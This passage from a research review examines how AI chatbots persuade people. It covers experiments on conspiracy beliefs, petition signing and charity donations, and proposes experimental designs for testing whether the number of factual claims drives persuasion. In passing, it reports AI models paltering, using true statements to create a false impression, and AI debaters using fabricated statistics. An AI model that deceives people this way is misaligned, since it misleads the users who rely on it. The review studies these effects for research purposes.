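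That 64 per cent may be too high, because it covers only the conversations in which the AI complied, and the instruction affected whether it did. The AI probably refused most often when the true evidence for a theory was thinnest, which would leave the easier cases. On the other hand, the two versions of GPT-4o talked to separately recruited samples, so differences between the samples could account for some of the drop. An AI told to be truthful may also hedge more or sound less certain.

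Accurate claims could still mislead. Even without the instruction, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about the same as the average. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, an AI can mention a real government cover-up but leave out why it is unrelated to the theory.

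Accuracy can therefore matter even if people respond to a false claim much as they would to a true one that sounds equally good. An AI that must stick to the truth has fewer good-sounding claims to choose from, especially when its conclusion is false, as it was for about nine in ten of these theories. This may be less of a disadvantage on policy questions, where there is usually real evidence on both sides.

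### Signing a petition

People do not always act differently when their beliefs change. In a later experiment by the same team, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. But the share of participants who said they would publicly post in support of the theory rose by no more than 9 percentage points for any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

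*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could get people to sign one of several real petitions, on topics such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The two experiments included 14,779 UK adults. Only people who entered their name and email address and completed every step counted as having signed. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

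The first experiment crossed five models with three types of prompt, which gives 15 conditions. The second compared eight prompts, each built around a strategy. In both, the conditions in which participants reported learning more also changed attitudes more, but they did not produce more signatures:

| Correlation of self-reported learning with... | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 strategies) |
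|---|---|---|
| the effect on support for the petition | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| the effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The estimates in the lower row are imprecise because there are so few conditions. A standard approximation gives intervals of about −0.6 to 0.4 and −0.8 to 0.6, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. Each condition in the first experiment also had only about 430 participants, few enough that chance could move each estimate of signing by a couple of points and hide a real pattern. Still, the contrast with the upper row appeared twice and is too large to dismiss.

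The comparisons between prompts do not depend on participants' accounts of what they learned. In the first experiment, the information prompt about the petition's issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but the two had about the same effect on signing (12 and 13 percentage points, respectively). In the second experiment, the information prompt was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signing (16.2 points). A "mega" prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies had the largest effect on signing (23.7 points), followed by a prompt that had people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) and one that led them through a series of growing commitments (20.6 points).

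One possible reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. In exploratory analyses, attitudes moved mostly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. People who already want to end child poverty may respond better to being asked for a commitment than to more statistics.

These results limit the scope of the information explanation but also lend it some support. The information prompt did not increase signing more than the other prompts did, as it should have if it made the AI more persuasive in general. It seems to affect attitudes in particular. Information could explain this, but the prompt also tells the AI to avoid emotional appeals, and emotion may matter more for action.

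The information prompt still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, about two thirds of the largest increase, and no condition stopped the AI from using facts, so the results don't show that information fails to make people act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also don't report how many claims the AI made. They compared prompts rather than measured amounts of information, relying on earlier evidence that the information prompt greatly increases the number of claims.

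### Learning something and feeling that you have

The correlations with learning are weaker evidence about the mechanism than the comparisons between prompts, because participants rated their learning after the conversation, when a change of mind could already have affected their ratings.

This was especially likely in the 2025 experiments, which used a similar rating. After giving their final attitude, participants saw their overall scores from before and after the conversation and how their attitude had changed, and were asked to explain why. They rated whether they had learned a lot only after this, and having learned something new is an obvious explanation for a change of mind.

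Across the prompts in those experiments, attitudes correlated more strongly with reported learning (0.90) than with the number of claims (0.77). The intervals overlap heavily, but we would expect this pattern if the learning ratings partly reflected persuasion, or if participants were better than GPT-4o at judging how much useful information they had received.

Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made far more claims than GPT-4.5 but was less persuasive, and participants reported learning less from it (74.8 against 78.6 on a 0–100 scale). Their ratings therefore followed persuasion rather than the number of claims. Perhaps people learned less from Grok-3 because so many of its claims were inaccurate or irrelevant, or perhaps they reported learning less because it had persuaded them less.

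The petition experiments rule out only a crude version of this objection, in which people report learning whenever they end up thinking or doing what the AI argued for. In that case, reported learning should have correlated with signing too. But if people whose attitudes changed infer that they must have learned something, reported learning would correlate with attitude change and not with signing, because many of those who signed had supported the petition all along. The same correlations would appear if learning did cause the attitude change.

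### Donations to a charity

One result seems to show that facts can drive action. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children, after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier campaigns. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 per cent, a difference of 14.7 percentage points (11.3 to 18.1).

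The researchers chose the facts about impact because a similar prompt had worked for petitions. But the experiment tested only one model with one prompt, so there is no version of the AI without the facts for comparison. The 14.7 pp is the total effect of replacing these canvassers with this AI, and it could come from any difference between them. It is quite plausible that Claude would have raised a similar amount with another strategy, since all eight prompts tested for petitions worked, with modest differences between them.

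Participants' ratings don't show that the facts were the cause either. Participants rated the AI furthest above the canvassers on helping people plan how to act (15.0 points), followed by getting them to commit (12.6). Information about impact, which the prompt had asked for, came third (10.3).

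## Experimental designs that could isolate the number of claims

If researchers set the number of claims at random, participants who received many claims would be like those who received few, so curiosity or scepticism could not explain a difference in their attitudes. This would satisfy the part of sequential ignorability that ordinary experiments have to assume. However, adding claims also changes other features of a message, and even a perfect estimate of the claims' effect on attitudes would not show how much of a prompt's effect passes through them.

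### The closest existing experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised the number of claims in AI messages while holding their length fixed. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) came closest in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They showed 304 Americans AI-written comments on 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated each statement before and after reading the comment. Low-detail comments contained one fact, one citation and at most one statistic, while high-detail comments contained at least two of each. They also varied how confident the wording was.

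High detail moved ratings 3.72 points further towards the AI's position than low detail (standard error 1.16) and multiplied the odds of switching sides by about 2.4. Both estimates apply to hesitantly worded comments, the reference group in the regression, but the effect of detail did not differ significantly between levels of confidence. The published average shifts for high and low detail are both 11.6, which must be a misprint, because the averages for the three confidence levels imply an overall mean of about 13.1. If 11.6 is right for low detail, the high-detail average should be about 14.7, which is 3 points higher.

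Wu and colleagues produced the high-detail comments by giving the language model its own low-detail comment and more facts to add. They describe no control for length, so the 3.72 points could come from facts, citations, statistics or extra words. The study also compares one fact with two or more, which gives little evidence about the effect of adding claims when a chatbot already makes twenty.

Other recent experiments either varied something close to the number of claims or tested a different audience. *Tailored Truths* (2025) compared AI debaters with and without fabricated statistics and found them broadly similar, but it had only 33 participants. It estimated that a single AI-written argument moved someone in the intended direction 45.9 per cent of the time, plus or minus 17. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number of arguments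 and found no clear trend, but the readers were language models.

Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages customised to the reader, or delivered through interaction, persuaded people little more than one generic message. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that a check of the texts found the same facts and claims in every group. This design varies the presentation and holds the information fixed, the reverse of what is needed to isolate the number of claims, so it can't show what more information would do.

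### Randomising the mediator

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, worked out what researchers can learn about a mechanism by manipulating the mediator. In their parallel design, researchers randomly assign participants to one of two experiments. In the first, a standard experiment, they randomise only the prompt and do not control how many claims the AI makes. In the second, they randomise both the prompt and the number of claims, for example with software that drafts each reply under the assigned prompt and then adds or removes claims to reach the assigned number.

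The quota experiment identifies the average attitude for every combination of prompt and number of claims. From these averages we can calculate the effect of going from 5 claims to 20 under either prompt, and the controlled direct effect of the prompt at 5 claims or at 20. We cannot calculate the natural indirect effect, because people whose conversations would have contained 5 claims under the basic prompt may respond to 5 claims differently from everyone else, and we cannot tell who they are from the quota experiment.

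The crossover design addresses this by using each participant twice. Someone who gets the basic prompt first, and receives five claims, then gets the information prompt with the number of claims fixed at five. Comparing these participants' attitudes after the second conversation with the attitudes of people who started with the information prompt, measured after their first conversation, gives the average indirect effect, provided that the first conversation doesn't affect attitudes after the second. Encouragement designs are for cases where researchers can influence the number of claims but not fix it, perhaps by asking the AI for "a few more facts".

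| Design | What researchers assign | What they learn about the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experiment | Prompt | A range that always includes zero |
| Parallel | Prompt for everyone, number of claims for some | A range, or an exact value if claims are worth the same to each person under both prompts |
| Crossover | Order of the prompts, with the first conversation's number of claims repeated in the second | An exact value, if the first conversation has no lasting effect |
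| Parallel encouragement | Prompt, plus a nudge towards more or fewer claims for some | A range, which is most informative for conversations that respond to the nudge |
| Crossover encouragement | Order of the prompts, plus a nudge towards the first number for some | An exact value for conversations that repeat the first number only when nudged |

The ranges, and the exact value in the last row, apply when the mediator and the outcome each have two values, such as few or many claims for the mediator and agreement or disagreement for the outcome. The encouragement designs also assume that the nudge affects attitudes only through the number of claims, and that it never moves that number in the opposite direction from the one intended.

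Imai and colleagues simulated a population to match an experiment in which a negative news story about a Latino immigrant raised opposition to immigration from 64 to 82 per cent, possibly by making readers anxious. In the simulation, the true indirect effect under the negative story was 30 percentage points. An ordinary experiment could only place it between −17.5 and 82.5 points, however many people took part. The parallel design narrows the range to between 9.0 and 69.3 points, and the parallel encouragement design to between 2.6 and 71.8. Both ranges are entirely above zero, so the effect must be positive, but they are too wide to give a useful estimate of its size.

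The crossover design is less suited to persuasion research than it seems, because the first conversation is meant to change people's minds and its effect may last into the second. A two-week gap was enough in a survey that asked the same people about high-skilled and low-skilled immigrants, but it would hardly be enough here, since the AI in the experiments with elite debaters still had a detectable effect after five to ten months.

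### An effect of claims and a share of the prompt's effect

Researchers often use a simpler two-step strategy, which Imai and colleagues call the "causal chain" approach. One experiment shows that the treatment changes the mediator, another shows that the mediator changes the outcome, and the researcher multiplies the two effects. The product can misstate the mediated effect when the two effects vary from person to person.

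In an invented example, each extra claim moves half of the participants by 0.4 pp and has no effect on the rest. An experiment that randomises the number of claims would correctly report an average of 0.2 pp per claim. The information prompt adds 10 claims per conversation on average, so the chain approach credits claims with 2 pp. The truth depends on who receives the extra claims:

| Extra claims for the receptive half | Extra claims for the other half | Chain estimate (pp) | True indirect effect (pp) |
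|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying the average effects can even give the wrong sign. Suppose the prompt adds 12 claims for half of the participants, and each claim moves them by −0.1 pp. For the other half, it removes 2 claims, and each claim moves them by 0.4 pp. On average, the prompt adds 5 claims and each claim persuades by 0.15 pp, which gives a product of 0.75 pp, but the average indirect effect is −1 pp.

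The parallel design does better because it subtracts effects instead of multiplying them. If the prompt in the table also has a direct effect of 1 pp on everyone, its total effect is 5, 3 or 1 pp, depending on the row. The quota experiment gives a controlled direct effect of 1 pp in each case, and subtracting that from the total leaves the correct 4, 2 or 0 pp.

Subtraction works only if an extra claim changes a given person's attitude by the same amount under both prompts, which is doubtful if the information prompt also improves the arguments. Researchers can check this assumption on average by testing whether the prompt's effect is the same at 5 claims as at 20, but passing the check doesn't prove that the assumption holds for each person. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the mediator helps half of the people under treatment and harms them under control, while the other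 half respond the opposite way. These differences cancel on average, so the population passes the check, but subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1, the largest possible.

Writing the messages in advance could avoid this problem. If the AI writes without input from the reader, the reader can't influence the number of claims, so within one topic the number that the basic prompt would have produced is unrelated to how that reader responds. Researchers could then give the AI the information prompt, have it match the numbers of claims it made under the basic prompt, and show those messages to new readers. Imai and colleagues propose a similar design for studying racial discrimination in hiring. Researchers would take real résumés from Black applicants, change only the names to white-sounding ones, and send the two versions to different employers.

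### Is an assigned claim like a spontaneous one?

All of these designs assume consistency, meaning that sixteen claims a researcher imposes have the same effect as sixteen the AI would have made anyway. If that assumption fails, the quota experiment still measures the effect of imposing claims, but it can't be used to explain how the prompt works.

In some fields the main worry is that participants will notice the manipulation. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment that used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the brain while people decided whether to accept an unfair offer of money. Everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether it was on, which makes the consistency assumption more believable. Readers of AI messages wouldn't know about a quota on claims either, so any violation of consistency is more likely to come from the claims themselves.

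An AI that chooses its own facts will probably use the best ones first. Suppose it has 20 facts on a topic, and the best adds 0.57 pp, the next 0.54, and so on down to zero. Going from 5 to 10 claims then adds 0.36 pp per claim, and going from 10 to 20 adds only about 0.14. If a researcher draws the claims at random instead, each adds 0.285 pp on average, however many there are. Both results are right, but the random draw measures the effect of quantity with average quality held constant. A company deciding whether to ask its chatbot for more facts needs to know how much the next-best fact would add.

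### A factorial experiment for AI messages

A feasible experiment would give each participant one persuasive message on a policy issue, with 4, 10 or 16 relevant claims in either 450 or 900 words. At about 25 words per claim, 16 claims just fit into 450 words. The range includes the median of seven claims per conversation that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, but its maximum is well below the 37 claims that the unrestricted AI made against the debaters.

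Telling a chatbot to use more or fewer facts would not by itself isolate the number of claims. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that prompting for different persuasive styles also changes length considerably, and that prompting for shorter text can make it less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues asked for short replies, the number of words fell by half, but the number of claims fell by only a third.

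Researchers could assemble the messages from individual claims. For each issue, they would collect perhaps 40 claims, have fact-checkers verify them, and ask a separate group of people to rate how strong, relevant and believable each one is. A computer would then randomly draw 4, 10 or 16 claims for each participant. Because the draw is random, the claims would be of equal quality on average, however many a message contains. The researchers could also compare messages with and without a particular claim to see whether a few claims account for most of the persuasive effect.

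The remaining space would contain filler with nothing to check, such as restatements of the position and transitions between points. The raters have judged this filler as fluent as the claims. Some participants would instead read 4 relevant claims and 12 true but irrelevant ones, such as the year a town installed its first street cameras. This placebo would test whether any list of precise facts impresses readers. Finally, half of the participants in every group would wait 90 seconds for the message, and the others would get it immediately.

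| Feature | Explanation it removes | What could still be going on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word counts | Messages with more claims persuade because they are longer | Claims take the place of filler, which has effects of its own |
| Random draws from a rated pool | Messages with more claims contain better ones on average | A longer list is likelier to include the one claim that suits a reader |
| Filler matched for fluency | Messages with few claims are badly written | Filler is vaguer than facts, however well it reads |
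| Irrelevant true facts | Any precise detail makes the writer seem well informed | Irrelevant facts may look evasive and put readers off |
| Delay assigned separately | Instant replies leave no time for doubts | Repeated waits in a conversation may do more harm than a single one |
| Text fixed in advance | Curious or stubborn readers draw out more claims | The message can't answer a reader's own objections |

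The filler problem is partly solvable, because the design varies length as well as claims. If a message has $N$ claims of 25 words each, a total length of $L$ words, an effect of $\beta$ per added claim and an effect of $\varphi$ per word of filler, then

$$Y = \alpha + \beta N + \varphi(L-25N) = \alpha + (\beta-25\varphi)N + \varphi L$$

Comparing messages of equal length therefore gives $\beta-25\varphi$, the effect of a claim minus the effect of the 25 words of filler it displaces. Comparing short and long messages with equally many claims gives $\varphi$, the effect of one word of filler. If 450 more words of filler lowered persuasion by 0.9 pp, $\varphi$ would be −0.002 pp, and an estimate of 0.30 pp per claim from the equal-length comparison would correspond to a $\beta$ of 0.25 pp. This calculation assumes that the effects are linear, so that, for example, readers don't tire of the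 hundredth word of filler faster than the tenth.

Language models could help write the parts, but the researchers would have to check the finished messages, because using a model to change one feature of a text is what Feldman and colleagues call "rarely 'surgical'" and tends to disturb related features. The system that Bamberger and colleagues built might help. It forces each step of an argument to open with chosen words on a chosen theme, and the researchers could pick these at random.

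The largest drawback of fixed messages is the loss of live dialogue. This may not change the size of the effect much, given the results of Argyle et al. and the finding that a single message kept about four fifths of the dialogue's effect on conspiracy beliefs. But the volume hypothesis is about conversations, and a fact that answers an objection may have an effect that the same fact lacks in a prepared text. Once the fixed messages had shown whether the number of claims matters, a later experiment could impose quotas on claims in live chats.

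### How many participants?

The natural estimate to test is Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 finding that persuasion increased by 0.30 percentage points per additional claim. They used a machine-learning model to predict the average number of claims in each randomised condition, then related those predictions to persuasion. Other features differed between the conditions, so the causal effect of each claim could be smaller or larger.

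For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a slope $b$ at the usual 5 per cent level, the required sample is roughly

$$n = \frac{(2.8\,\sigma/b)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of final attitudes after adjusting for starting attitudes. With equal groups at 4, 10 and 16 claims, the variance of $N$ is 24. The intervals that Costello and colleagues published imply a $\sigma$ of about 20 points for conspiracy beliefs. If policy attitudes are similar, a slope of 0.30 pp requires about 1,450 people, pooled over both lengths and both delays. A $\sigma$ of 14 would bring this down to about 700, and one of 23 would raise it to about 1,900.

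The calculation assumes that persuasion rises linearly with the number of claims, that no participants drop out, and that a claim persuades as much in a prepared message as in conversation. The placebo condition requires about 480 more participants to detect the expected 3.6 pp advantage of 12 relevant facts over 12 irrelevant ones. The total sample would still be much smaller than the tens of thousands of people who took part in the 2025 experiments.

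More ambitious questions need larger samples. Detecting an effect of 0.10 pp per claim, which would fit the short-reply result better, would take about 13,000 people. Detecting a difference of 0.30 pp between the slopes in short and long messages would take about 5,800. Distinguishing a logarithmic curve from a straight line would take around 21,000, because at 3.7 pp per log unit, the value suggested by the slowed AI, the middle group would sit only 0.8 pp above the straight line between the other two.

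Having each participant read messages on several issues, as Wu and colleagues did, would reduce these numbers. But someone who has just read 16 facts about one policy may find 4 facts about the next one thin.

### What readers infer from the number

Readers may draw conclusions from how many claims a text makes, as well as from their content. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem with 3,080 Americans who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. The text called the country a democracy for some readers and not for others. Readers of the democratic version also thought the country more likely to be rich, mostly white and Christian, and an American ally, and the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten background characteristics the researchers asked about. The effect of the word "democracy" on support for an attack therefore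 can't be attributed to the country's form of government alone.

Information equivalence is the assumption that all versions of a text leave readers with the same beliefs about such background features. Dafoe and colleagues show that the exclusion restriction implies it, so if information equivalence fails, the exclusion restriction fails too. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* proposes designs that manipulate a mediator by giving people information about it, and these need a similar assumption.

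Someone who reads 16 facts in favour of facial recognition may infer that the writer is an expert, or that there is little to be said on the other side. Whether these inferences are a problem for the experiment depends on the question it is meant to answer. A regulator who wants to know what happens when chatbots make more claims should count them as part of the effect. But if a researcher wants to know whether the content of the facts persuades people, the inferences are an alternative explanation for the result.

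One remedy is to state the background features, for instance by telling every reader that the same AI wrote all the messages. In the nuclear weapons experiment, adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but not about religion, race or oil. Asking readers to think of the country in the abstract did not reduce the differences.

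Describing a chance event in the story worked best. In that version, the country had been a fragile democracy until a gunman shot its president. The president either died, which led to a coup, or survived. Readers had less reason to think that a dictatorship that arose this way was a different sort of country, and most of the differences in their beliefs shrank.

The equivalent for AI messages would be to tell readers that a computer had 20 relevant facts and randomly drew 4 or 16 of them. Readers could then infer nothing about the writer from the number. The explanation would have to include the odds, because a similar approach in an experiment on subsidised childcare did not fully work, perhaps because people who won a place in a lottery concluded that there were plenty of places. Readers who see 4 facts would also know that 16 more exist, and may be persuaded by those unseen facts. Researchers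 could give the explanation to a random half of the participants and ask everyone how expert the writer seemed and how strong the opposing case is. If the explanation made those answers similar for 4 and 16 facts, and the extra claims still persuaded people, inferences about the writer could not be the main reason.
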